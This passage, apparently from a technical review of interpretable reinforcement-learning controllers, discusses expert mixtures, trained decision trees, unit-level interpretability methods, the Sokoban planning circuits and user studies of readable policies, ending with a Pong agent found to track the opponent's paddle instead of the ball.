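The eight rules for Cheetah run contain 822 parameters: 17 weights for each of six joints in every rule, plus six shared constants. The router that chooses among them is a network with three layers of 1,024 units. It has about 2.1 million parameters, about twice as many as the SAC actor in the same experiments. Most of the difficulty of interpreting the original policy may have moved into the router.

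This can make an explanation misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose an engineer asks whether the height of the torso affected an action, and the active rule gives height a weight of zero. The router may still have picked that rule because of the height. Wabartha and Pineau point this out, and describe their controller as interpretable only once the choice of sub-policy is given. An engineer can list what the other seven rules would have done in the same state, but can't easily tell how much the state would have to change before the router picked one of them.

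We don't know how large the router has to be. Wabartha and Pineau tried several sizes on Cheetah run, starting from two layers of 64 units, and chose the one with the best returns. In the mazes, they used three layers of 64. A much smaller router might therefore work nearly as well on the robots, but even 64 units per layer are far too many for a person to interpret.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) warns of the same problem in language models, where a router trained purely for performance may not reflect any property of the experts that people can interpret. In control, *SAC-MoE* (2025) trains a router and its experts together for systems whose physics switches between modes. The method is meant to improve control, not readability, so neither part needs to be simple.

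### A router with linear scores

Vincze and colleagues make the router as simple as the experts. In their method, SMoSE, the router gives each of eight experts a score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the expert with the highest score acts:

π(s) = g₁(s) θ₁s + … + g₈(s) θ₈s

g(s) = TOP₁(softmax(Θs))

Here Θ is the router's weights and θₘ those of expert m. The softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and TOP₁ replaces the largest share with 1 and the others with 0. The softmax doesn't affect which expert is chosen, but it helps training because each share depends on all the scores. Every update can therefore adjust the whole router, not only the part that scored the chosen expert.

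The border between two experts' regions is where their scores are equal, and it is always flat. Each region therefore has at most seven sides, one for each other expert. Deproost and colleagues' Voronoi cells also have flat borders, but SMoSE has only eight regions, and reward determines their borders.

To stop a few experts from doing all the work, Vincze and colleagues add two penalties of the form

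penalty = ½ × (standard deviation / mean)²

One penalty compares how strongly the router prefers each expert across a batch of states. The other compares how likely each expert would be to be chosen if the random noise in the scores were redrawn. (The printed formulas use the experts' actions where the router's scores would make sense, probably by mistake.) A penalty of this form is 0 if eight experts share the work equally and 3.5 if one does all of it. The researchers weight the penalties by 0.1, which they chose after trying values from 0.01 to 1.

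For Walker2d, the paper counts 1,872 parameters, but nearly half of them only set how randomly the experts act during training. The finished controller needs 1,008, with 144 in the router and 108 in each of the eight experts. A linear score is still not easy to interpret when it has many terms. The score of Walker2d's fifth expert has nine large terms, and a reader has to compare the total with seven other scores. *RouterInterp* (2026) likewise reports that the routers in language models, which are usually linear, select experts based on multiple features.

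To help readers, Vincze and colleagues fit one decision tree per expert to the router's recorded choices. Each tree has a depth of three and outputs yes or no for whether its expert should act. A person can trace an output in three steps, but the trees are copies of the router, so their fidelity is again in question. Because each tree is evaluated separately, two can output yes in the same state, or all eight can output no, whereas the router always picks exactly one expert.

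### What eight experts can earn

The table compares SMoSE's average returns with those of a SAC network with two layers of 256 units. Vincze and colleagues chose to use eight experts as a compromise between return and readability.

| Task | 3 experts | 8 experts | 32 experts | Large SAC network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,921 | 4,224 | 4,178 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,358 | 2,816 | 3,329 | 2,636 |
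| HalfCheetah | 6,350 | 7,310 | 7,970 | 11,810 |
| Ant | 3,217 | 3,245 | 3,523 | 5,255 |
| Reacher | −6.57 | −5.49 | −4.95 | −3.75 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 45 | 47 | 69 |

On Walker2d, eight linear experts come within 3% of the large network's return, and on Hopper they do slightly better. On HalfCheetah and Ant, they earn 38% less than the large network. Ant's average is low partly because three of the ten training runs got worse towards the end. On HalfCheetah, most of the gap remains even with 32 experts. A plain network with about as many parameters as SMoSE earned 8,992 there, so roughly 2,800 of the 4,500 points lost are associated with the smaller size and 1,700 with the readable form.

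SMoSE does worst on Swimmer, probably because of how SAC trains it. The form of the controller can't be the cause, because SMoSE with eight identical experts would be a single linear policy, and Mania and colleagues' random search found linear policies that scored 365 on Swimmer. SAC's own networks also did badly on this task, while PPO's averaged 93.

Vincze and colleagues also report that SMoSE beats earlier readable controllers on every task except Swimmer, but this evidence is weaker. They estimated the earlier results by eye from published plots. The figures for Akrour and colleagues' 40 experts come from PyBullet, where the robots are heavier and the tasks generally harder than in MuJoCo, the simulator used for SMoSE. The comparison also lists the same return, 2,210.5, for Ant and HalfCheetah, which looks like a copying error.

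### Trees trained on reward

A decision tree with linear rules in its leaves is also a set of simple experts, with the tree's questions as the router. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues) describes how to train such trees, called ICCTs, with SAC and an ordinary critic. The eight-leaf LunarLander tree that averaged 300.5 is an ICCT.

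A yes-or-no question causes the same difficulty as a hard choice of expert, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Earlier methods trained a soft tree, in which each question weighs all the inputs and sends a share y of the decision to one branch and the rest to the other:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − b)))

Here w and b are the question's weights and threshold, and α sets how sharp the split is. The action is a mixture of all the leaves. After training, the engineer hardens the tree by keeping only the input with the largest weight in each question and replacing the shares with yes-or-no answers. The result is a new policy that has not itself been trained. In Paleja and colleagues' experiments, a soft tree with linear leaves scored 289 on LunarLander, while its hardened version scored −127. On a pendulum task, the score fell from 1,000 to 84.

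Even during training, an ICCT computes each action using one input per question and following one branch. Only the gradient calculation treats these choices as soft, so the policy that earns the reward is the same one that people read. Adding Gumbel noise, as the HyperCombinator does during its updates, lowered the LunarLander score from 258 to 162 for trees with two inputs per rule.

Their experiments also allow a fairly direct comparison of copying and training. The copied trees below learned to imitate a large network using DAgger. Like the trees in the next column, they have a fixed action in each leaf. In the last three tasks, an autonomous car smooths the flow of simulated traffic.

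| Task | Copied tree, fixed actions | Trained tree, fixed actions | Trained tree, two inputs per rule | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 777 | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 192 | 258 | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 395 | 374 | 459 | 478 |
| Ring road, one lane | 121.5 | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.7 |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1,249 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,012 |
| Figure-eight road | 1,114 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 1,104 |

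With fixed actions in the leaves, the trained trees scored higher on three tasks and the copied trees on the other three, so direct training had no general advantage when the trees had the same form. Linear rules helped on every task, although the copied tree still did best on the figure-eight road. The large network's average was low on the multi-lane ring road because its training runs were very uneven. A network with 3,266 parameters scored 1,240 there, so the trees' lead doesn't show that they can express something a network can't.

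Later research is consistent with this. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) compared several kinds of trained tree on LunarLander and BipedalWalker, and concluded that the choice of tree matters less when the leaves hold linear rules. On BipedalWalker, ICCTs did much better when shallow, while a rival design did much better when deep.

Other successors change what the questions or leaves contain. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) lets each question weigh several inputs but penalises it for relying on many. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts ICCTs to discrete actions and gives them inputs whose meanings a person can name, which is essential if the agent receives images as input. *Interpretable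 reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) still hardens its trees after training, so they risk the kind of loss that Paleja and colleagues measured.

### Do readable experts make a readable controller?

SMoSE is a good test of this question because both its router and its experts are linear. Vincze and colleagues interpret all eight experts for Reacher, an arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Let x and y be the target's coordinates, measured from the shoulder. Let Δx and Δy be the fingertip's coordinates minus the target's. Leaving out small terms, expert 5 is

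score = 3.5Δx

shoulder torque = 5.9y − 5.2Δy

elbow torque = −3.4x + 13y

This expert tends to act when the fingertip is well to the right of the target. The second term of its shoulder rule corrects the fingertip's height only when the fingertip is to the right of the shoulder. If the fingertip is too high, Δy is positive and the term turns the shoulder clockwise, which lowers a fingertip to the right of the shoulder but raises one to the left. The rule doesn't distinguish the two cases. It usually works because a fingertip far to the right of the target is usually also to the right of the shoulder, so even this fairly sensible expert makes sense only together with the router.

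Expert 3 is harder to understand:

score = 3.9y − 5.8Δy

shoulder torque = 2.9y + 4.8Δx

elbow torque = −3.6x + 2.4Δx + 5.0Δy

Suppose the target is at (0.1, 0.1) and the fingertip is directly below the shoulder at (0, −0.1), so Δx = −0.1 and Δy = −0.2. Expert 3 scores highest at 1.55, just ahead of expert 4 at 1.40. Expert 3's shoulder torque is 0.29 − 0.48 = −0.19, which turns the arm clockwise and moves the fingertip left, although the target is above and to the right. Its elbow formula gives −1.6, beyond the limit of −1, so the elbow also turns clockwise at full strength.

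Vincze and colleagues agree that most of expert 3's terms push the arm away from the target, and suggest that this "likely builds momentum" for other experts to use in later steps. They say that expert 4 also tends to move away from the target, but don't explain why. The momentum idea is reasonable, since the mountain car also has to back up first. We could confirm it for the car by working through the equations of motion, but for the arm it remains a guess about how several experts combine, even though every weight is available.

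The shortened formulas may also leave out important terms. Targets in this task are always within 0.2 of the shoulder, so the term 2.9y can't exceed 0.58. The arm's inputs include the sines and cosines of its joint angles, which can reach 1. An omitted weight of 0.6 on one of these could matter as much as the weight of 2.9 that the formula keeps on y.

The router's weights can also be misread. An expert's weight on torso height matters only in comparison with the other experts' weights on height. As the torso rises, the expert's score falls relative to those of experts with larger weights and rises relative to those of experts with smaller ones. Vincze and colleagues infer from the second Walker2d expert's weight of −2.1 that it probably acts when the torso's height is negative, but the height of a standing walker is never negative.

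In Lipton's terms, SMoSE's arm controller is close to simulatable for a single step, since a patient person can calculate eight scores and two torques. It is less decomposable than it looks, because an expert's purpose depends on when the router selects it and which experts act before and after it. Akrour and colleagues could name the hopper's experts because each one came with a real pose and they watched the order in which the experts took over. To understand the arm's experts in a similar way, an engineer could record which experts usually follow expert 3, then set expert 3's torques to zero and check whether the arm still reaches the target as quickly. If the arm is just as quick, the momentum explanation is wrong.

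## Can the original network be taken apart without replacing it?

Imitating a network, or training simple experts to replace it, produces a different controller. Another approach is to keep the trained network and look inside it for parts whose function a person can state. The explanation then describes the controller in use, and the search itself doesn't lower the return because the network doesn't have to change.

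Knowing when a part of the network is active doesn't show whether the policy relies on it. Suppose a unit in a walking robot's policy switches on whenever the left foot touches the ground. The unit may help control the stride, or it may pick up the foot sensor's signal without later layers using it much. To find out, we have to intervene, for instance by forcing the unit to zero while the robot walks. A change in gait would show that the unit matters, but no change could mean either that the unit is irrelevant or that another unit does the same job.

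### Groups of units

Ordinary training doesn't favour tidy groups of units, so Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, change the training to encourage them. They give every unit a position on a plane, with one row per layer, and add a penalty for each connection:

penalty = λ × sum of log(d × |w| + 1)

Here w is the connection's weight, d is the distance between the two units (adjusted by a constant), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 1 adds a penalty of 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 1.39 at a distance of 3. At a distance of 1, two weights of 1 add 1.39 in total, while a single weight of 2 adds 1.10. The penalty therefore favours a few strong, short connections. During training, the algorithm also swaps the positions of units within a layer when this lowers the penalty. Afterwards it deletes the smallest weights and trains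 the network a little longer without the penalty.

To find the resulting groups, or modules, Soligo and colleagues start with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method that groups points whose links to each other are stronger than chance would produce. On layered networks it tends to split one module into several pieces, so they merge neighbouring groups for as long as this raises a score with two parts. The first is isolation, the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. For example, if the internal weights total 9 and those crossing the module's border total 1, its isolation is 0.9. The second is agreement with another grouping, based on which units' outputs rise and fall together.

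The experiments used three small grid worlds and PPO policies with two layers of 32 units. In two of the worlds, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In the third, it must reach the correct one of two keys. The modules handled different directions of movement. For example, one chose between left and right, and another between up and down. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key.

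To test a module, the researchers replaced all its weights with −50. This reduced up and down moves by 95% in one network, and forward and backward moves by 83% in another. Some of this drop is expected, because a module presumably includes the weights that lead to its own actions. The failure rate is more informative. In the obstacle tasks, the share of actions ending in failure didn't rise, so the remaining modules still produced sensible moves. Reversing the signs of a module's weights did much more harm. In the key task, the ratio of successes to failures for up and down moves was 37 to 1 in the intact network, 9 to 1 with the module disabled, and 1 to 103 with its signs reversed.

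At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, this method lowered the return by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. The networks also had about 90% to 96% fewer parameters. The method can't take apart a network that has already been trained.

The tasks are also unusually easy to divide, because the inputs are positions relative to the agent and each action moves it along one axis. In a walking robot, by contrast, a torque at the knee affects the whole body, and Soligo and colleagues expect modules to be less independent in complex applications. But a penalised network can be useful even if it doesn't split into modules. Their policy for the video game Pong formed a single module, and its few remaining connections showed that it relied heavily on the opponent's position. When they removed that input and retrained the policy, performance fell only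 slightly.

### Sub-policies from a tree of units

A ReLU network can be split into smaller functions without special training. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* does this with a tree in which each node tests whether one hidden unit is on or off.

In the sub-policy at a given node, the units above that node stay in fixed states and the rest switch as usual. Take the tiny controller from earlier, where the action is ReLU(x + v) − 2 ReLU(v − x). If we hold the first unit on, we get

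action = x + v − 2 ReLU(v − x)

The original network follows this formula only where x + v is positive, but the sub-policy follows it everywhere. At x = −1 and v = 0, the network's action is −2 and the sub-policy's is −3. A sub-policy can therefore behave in ways the network never does.

The earlier count of 2^(d+1) − 1 sub-policies for one layer of d units assumes the questions come in a fixed order. If the order can vary, each unit can be held on, held off or left free, so there are 3^d sub-policies. Two units give nine, but 64 give about 3.4 × 10³⁰, so the researchers used networks small enough to check every sub-policy.

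They wanted to reuse these parts in new tasks, so they turned each sub-policy into options. An option runs the sub-policy for a fixed number of steps, and the agent can choose it as if it were a single action. To select useful options, they calculated how long an agent choosing at random would take to reproduce a known good run. With A actions and K options, a run of T steps that needs at least D decisions takes an expected

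Levin loss = T × (A + K)^D steps

An extra option increases the number of choices at each decision but may reduce the number of decisions. In one maze, the selected options reduced a run from 39 decisions to 10. With three actions and no options, the loss for that run is about 1.6 × 10²⁰. With 10 decisions and a hypothetical five options, it would be about 4 × 10¹⁰. The algorithm repeatedly adds the option that lowers the loss most, and stops when no option lowers it further. The sub-policies come from one set of tasks and the good runs from another, which favours parts that are useful more generally.

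On the hardest of three mazes, only the agent with these options learned an optimal policy. Options made from whole policies did worse, so decomposition found reusable behaviour. But the algorithm selects a part because it helps another agent, and that part may fix units in a combination of states that never occurs in the original network. A useful option is therefore weak evidence about how the original network works.

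### Steering a robot through single units

Neuroscientists have stimulated the motor cortex in monkeys and recorded which movements followed. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) does something similar with a trained policy. Its method, Policy Dissection, runs the policy for five episodes and records every unit's output along with quantities such as the robot's speed and turning rate. It then measures how strongly each frequency is present in short stretches of each recording. For every movement quantity, it selects the unit whose frequencies match best over time. Comparing frequencies helps because a unit that acts a few steps before a movement may match it poorly step by step, yet rise and fall at the same rate.

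A person can then steer the robot by overwriting that unit's output. The time lag between the unit's output and the movement indicates whether a positive value will increase or decrease the movement. The researchers usually find a suitable size for the value by trial and error.

In a driving simulator, policies trained in light traffic reached their destination in 75% of harder test drives. The success rate rose to 95% when a person could activate the selected units, which required key presses in only about three steps per drive. On a course full of obstacles, a four-legged robot that could not sense its surroundings covered 6.6 units of distance on its own and 16.9 with a person steering. A robot trained on that course with vision covered 18.6.

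These interventions on the network show that a single unit can control a direction or a speed, but they are weaker evidence of what the unit normally does. A two-legged robot trained only to move forward did a backflip when people simultaneously activated the units matched to height, pitch and knee force, though it doesn't do backflips in ordinary running. The method also always returns a best match, even if no unit specialises in the quantity being matched. In a steady gait, many joints move at the same frequency, so several units may match about equally well.

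### Describing what a unit responds to

Units are much easier to label if each has its own role. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measure how far units in small networks have separate roles in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They fit a decision tree that predicts each unit's output from the robot's state, and each path through the tree describes a condition. For each condition, they calculate how much more the most informative unit reveals about it than the second most informative unit does. The average difference, called the mutual information gap, is large when each condition has its own unit.

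In a network for HalfCheetah, one unit followed the phases of the stride, and another peaked when the robot was about to trip or flip over. The network had a sparse design with named layers of neurons, and its gap was 0.22, compared with 0.18 for ordinary layers. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, Hasani and Grosu, 2018) describes an earlier design in this tradition, which reused the wiring of a worm's touch reflex to control simple systems, including the mountain car.

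Across the networks tested, a larger gap tended to go with shorter descriptions, but short descriptions can be wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried to infer from a unit's output which condition held at that moment, but only 24% to 62% of the inferred rules were true of the robot's state, depending on the task and the network. A monitor that warns of a fall by watching one unit would need to be far more reliable.

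Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, label units with logical formulas. They divide each state variable into ranges, placing the borders where the network's estimate of future reward changes most. They then search for combinations of these ranges, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that match the states in which a unit is on. The score is

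Jaccard similarity = states where the unit is on and the formula is true / states where at least one of these holds

On LunarLander, one unit scored 0.98 with the formula "left leg touching and right leg touching", which is a very clear label. Another scored 0.999 with a formula that combines five conditions on rotation, sideways speed, leg contact and height. Jiang and colleagues describe this unit as a detector of high-energy states.

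A high score can also be misleading. If a unit is on in 95% of states, a formula that is always true scores 0.95 even though it is uninformative. Jiang and colleagues leave out units that are rarely on, but they don't mention leaving out units that are nearly always on.

Their causal test is too weak for the conclusion they draw. They took a state in which the lander was to the right of the pad and moved the lander to the left. A unit labelled "far right" switched off, and the agent fired its main engine instead of its left one. But moving the lander changes the input to the whole network, so other units may have caused the new choice. Overwriting that one unit, as Policy Dissection does, would be a better test.

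Wider networks earned similar rewards in this study, but their units matched the formulas less well. We would expect this if spare capacity lets a network spread one feature over many units.

### How one network plans its moves

Even a full set of accurate labels would not show how the units work together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the study of circuits, which are graphs of a network's components and the causal links between them. Researchers have used this approach to analyse one reinforcement-learning policy in unusual detail. The policy plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

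The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The layers run three times before every move, and the network keeps some of its internal values from one move to the next. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues nevertheless found internal values that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in circles, which gives the network more time to compute.

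In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to study another network of this type. A linear probe is a set of weighted sums of a network's internal values, trained to predict some fact. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes used only the 32 values for that square in one layer, and did far better than probes given the board itself.

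Laid out on the board, the predictions form routes that grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues tried to steer it towards a longer route by adding the probes' weights to its internal values. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for a box's path. Random changes of similar size worked in 4% to 34% of cases.

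Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found that many single channels already hold the plan. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. This made it possible to read the planning method from the weights:

1. The first weights place starting values next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
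2. Other weights extend each path a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. If two directions compete for one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

Several interventions support this account. When the researchers cut the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they forced positive values onto a wall, the network planned a route through it. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but it could solve a 40 × 40 level once the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 and replaced its output layers with a small probe.

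The table shows two tests of the labels. The third column compares each channel's values with those predicted from the board and the later moves. The last column shows how often editing the channels made the agent switch to an action the researchers had chosen.

| What the channels represent | Channels | Correlation with prediction | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future pushes of boxes | 20 | 66% | 86% |
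| Future moves of the agent | 10 | 51% | 53% |
| Paths in several directions | 29 | 48% | – |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | – | 99% |
| Next action, across the board | 4 | – | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or agent | 8 | 77% (targets) | – |
| No label found | 21 | 40% | – |

A correlation of 66% means that the prediction accounts for only about 44% of the variation in a channel (0.66 squared). The true figure is probably higher because the predictions used simple yes-or-no features, and Taufeeque and colleagues treat the correlations as lower limits. In another test, they erased what channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing it in the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The labels therefore identify the channels important for long-term planning quite well, though not perfectly.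 Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partially reverse-engineered the network.

The same mechanisms appeared in four other training runs, so they aren't peculiar to one network. But Sokoban suits the method because each position in a channel corresponds to a square on the board, which lets a researcher overlay a channel on the puzzle and inspect it. The hidden units in a walking robot's policy don't correspond to locations in this way.

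### Directions instead of units

In the tiny controller, neither unit represented position alone, but the difference between their values did. A sparse autoencoder searches for such combinations automatically. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of many quantities.

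The autoencoder is a second network with two parts. The encoder converts a layer's outputs into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder adds up one fixed direction for each non-zero number to rebuild the original outputs. Training typically minimises

error in the rebuilt outputs + λ × total size of the numbers in the list

A larger λ leaves fewer numbers active at once. Each position in the list is called a feature and ideally tracks a single quantity, such as whether the gripper is closed.

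*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to an agent that plays a game with hidden rules. Training also requires the autoencoders' features to predict the agent's choice of action, which discourages features with no bearing on behaviour. The researchers compare the features with concepts they defined in advance, such as the shape the agent selects. This comparison shows which concepts the features correlate with, but it does not test whether the features cause the agent's choices.

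*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests the effect of removing features from robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. The researchers set one feature at a time to zero while the robot worked and measured how often it still completed its task. In two of the networks, removing features chosen for their link to particular events reduced success almost equally on the tasks they were chosen for and on other tasks. So a feature that becomes active when the robot grasps a cup may belong to a more general part of handling objects. These robot policies learn mostly from demonstrations, so we can't assume that a policy trained on reward would give the same result.

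Any explanation built from these features is also incomplete, because the autoencoder doesn't rebuild the outputs exactly and no feature describes the part it misses.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid that gap by splitting the original network's weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version in which the components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and only a few should matter for any one input.

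In the tiny controller, the first unit receives x + v and the second receives v − x. We can split the weights into a position component, which adds x to the first unit and subtracts it from the second, and a velocity component, which adds v to both. The two components sum exactly to the original weights. When x is zero, we can remove the position component without changing the action.

The method was hard to train. On a hand-written network with known parts, it found approximately the right components, but small changes in the settings often led to very different results. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) resolves many of these problems by using smaller components and learning how much each one matters for a given input. It still relied on toy models whose known mechanisms made it easy to see which small components belonged together. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025)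 extends that method to small networks similar to language models. None of these tests involved a reinforcement-learning policy. The tiny controller suggests how the method might help with one, since the method could separate position from velocity even when every unit mixes them.

### What would a complete account need?

Except for the training penalty used to create modules, these methods can leave the controller and its return unchanged. A readable replacement may have a much lower return, as Ringer and Tokic's HalfCheetah tree did. But the tree fully describes the controller it defines, so an engineer can try to prove that it never takes a certain action. The Sokoban labels are not enough for such a proof, because one of the 21 unlabelled channels might matter in a state where the controller takes that action.

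A complete account of a network would have to be precise enough to run as a program. The program should choose the same actions as the network, including in states where the network behaves oddly. A good surrogate might pass that test too, so the program's steps must also correspond to parts of the network. If we disable a part of the network and the matching step in the program, both should go wrong in the same way.

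Changing whatever the account leaves out should also have no effect on the network's actions. For the Sokoban network, a researcher could replace the values in the 21 unlabelled channels with values from an unrelated level and count how many actions change. The published test was similar, but it erased only the values carried over from the previous step, and it did so for 16 labelled channels as well as those 21. We therefore can't tell how much of the 10.5% loss came from the unlabelled channels.

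Finally, the account has to be short. A list of every activation pattern in a ReLU policy, along with the linear rule for each, would meet all the other conditions but would be too long for anyone to read.

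## What can people do with a decomposed policy?

To test how useful a readable policy is, researchers can give people the tree, rules or program and see whether they can predict the agent's next action, find a fault, or change its behaviour as they intended. This is a more direct test than parameter counts or verification times. Researchers have complained for years that such tests are missing. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticised work that claimed tree policies were easier for people to interpret but offered no human experiments. Saulières lists 88 works on interpretable policies published up to 2024, yet in August 2026 Ringer and Tokic still considered controlled user studies necessary.

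### Predicting the next action

In the simplest kind of study, people trace a decision by hand. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, and a network. The researchers simplified the network by allowing each weight only two values and removing the activation functions. Participants used each policy to work out the action for five states. They were faster with the tree and the list, and rated both more interpretable than the network. When they saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it.

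That study reports speed and ratings but not accuracy. The experiment with 34 people described earlier did find better accuracy with trees.

Predicting an agent's behavior as it acts is harder because a person also has to follow the task. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had 48 people watch a robot help a human player build a house in the video game Minecraft. Each person watched three episodes of about ten minutes: one with no explanation, one with a short phrase stating the robot's current decision, and one with the robot's decision trees and their active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the game disappeared and participants answered multiple-choice questions.

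The explanations did not significantly change what people noticed on the screen, but both kinds helped them understand how the robot chose its actions. Only the trees significantly improved people's predictions of what the robot would do next, or would do if its inputs changed. This is good evidence that a readable policy can help people predict behaviour. But each tree had only four leaves, and the researchers had designed the trees by hand.

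In November 2026, *ReShap* reported a study in which 50 people used a tree copied from a PPO agent trained on the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. In each of four questions, participants received some input values and used the tree to find the action. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. *ReShap* gives thin evidence for its conclusion that the method preserves human comprehension and trust, because it charts the answers and ratings without reporting an average accuracy, an average rating or a statistical test. The study tested only one kind of readable model, so it can't show whether a tree was a better choice than a formula.

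The printed questions don't fit the printed tree either. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so nobody could take the first step with the listed values. The researchers may have replaced the tree after the experiment.

The printed trees are also only three levels deep. The returns in the table below come from the full trees, which are harder to read. The table gives each copy's return as a share of the original network's. It includes RoadRunner, a game in which a bird flees a coyote, and A2C, another actor-critic algorithm. It leaves out A2C on the two Atari games because those agents chose the same action in every state, so any copy would match them.

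| Task | Algorithm | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100% | 74% | 64% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100% | 87% | 42% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 103% | 107% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 99% | 91% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 82% | 99% | −258% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 46% | 198% | −1,471% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55% | 45% | −599% |

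Linear regression does badly because it treats the action's number as a quantity. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the network fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the regression's best prediction is the average, 2, which fires the main engine. Logistic regression avoids this by calculating a separate score for each action.

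### Better predictions don't always help

In a second Minecraft experiment, Paleja and colleagues had 30 people build the house with the robot themselves. They divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast each had built it alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with either the trees or no explanation, and the trees did not speed them up. Experts were slower with an explanation than without one. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more time reading the explanations than they saved by understanding the robot better.

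Even so, participants rated the robot with visible trees as more intelligent and as a better teammate than the one without an explanation. A favourable rating is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people work. A better test of trust would be to show people a sound policy and a faulty one, and check whether they trusted the faulty one less.

A later experiment isolated the effect of seeing the policy. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) assigned 50 people to five groups of ten. Each person played four rounds in each of two simulated kitchens, cooking soup with a computer-controlled partner. One group could look at the tree that controlled the partner between rounds. Another group had a partner controlled by the same tree but never saw it. Seeing the tree did not measurably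 improve the team's score.

With only ten players in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The tree was also so small after training and pruning, with two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, that players could perhaps learn as much by watching their partner. We can't tell from this result whether seeing a more complicated policy would help.

The group whose partner was a neural network outscored all the tree groups in the first kitchen. In the second, the only tree group it didn't significantly beat was the one that could edit its partner's tree. This is partly because the network performed better to begin with. With simulated partners, it had averaged 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees.

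### Pong and the wrong paddle

One suspicious rule may be enough to reveal a fault, even if an investigator can't predict every action. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) found such a rule in an agent that plays Pong.

Their agents, called SCoBots, divide the path from image to action into steps that people can inspect:

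1. A program lists the objects on the screen, with their positions and other properties.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations between objects, such as distances and speeds.
3. A network with two layers of 64 ReLU units learns, through PPO, to choose actions from these relations.
4. VIPER copies the network into a decision tree.

Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's decision for one Pong position and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's. The agent seemed to largely ignore the ball. They then noticed that the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a short delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%, so an agent can play well by following that paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to track reliably than the ball.

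To test this, they made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The trained agents' scores dropped to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary deep networks that had learned from the screen image. An earlier check on those networks had not revealed this problem. It used importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's choice, and these had marked both paddles and the ball, as we would expect for a competent player. Such maps show that an object matters but not how the network uses it.

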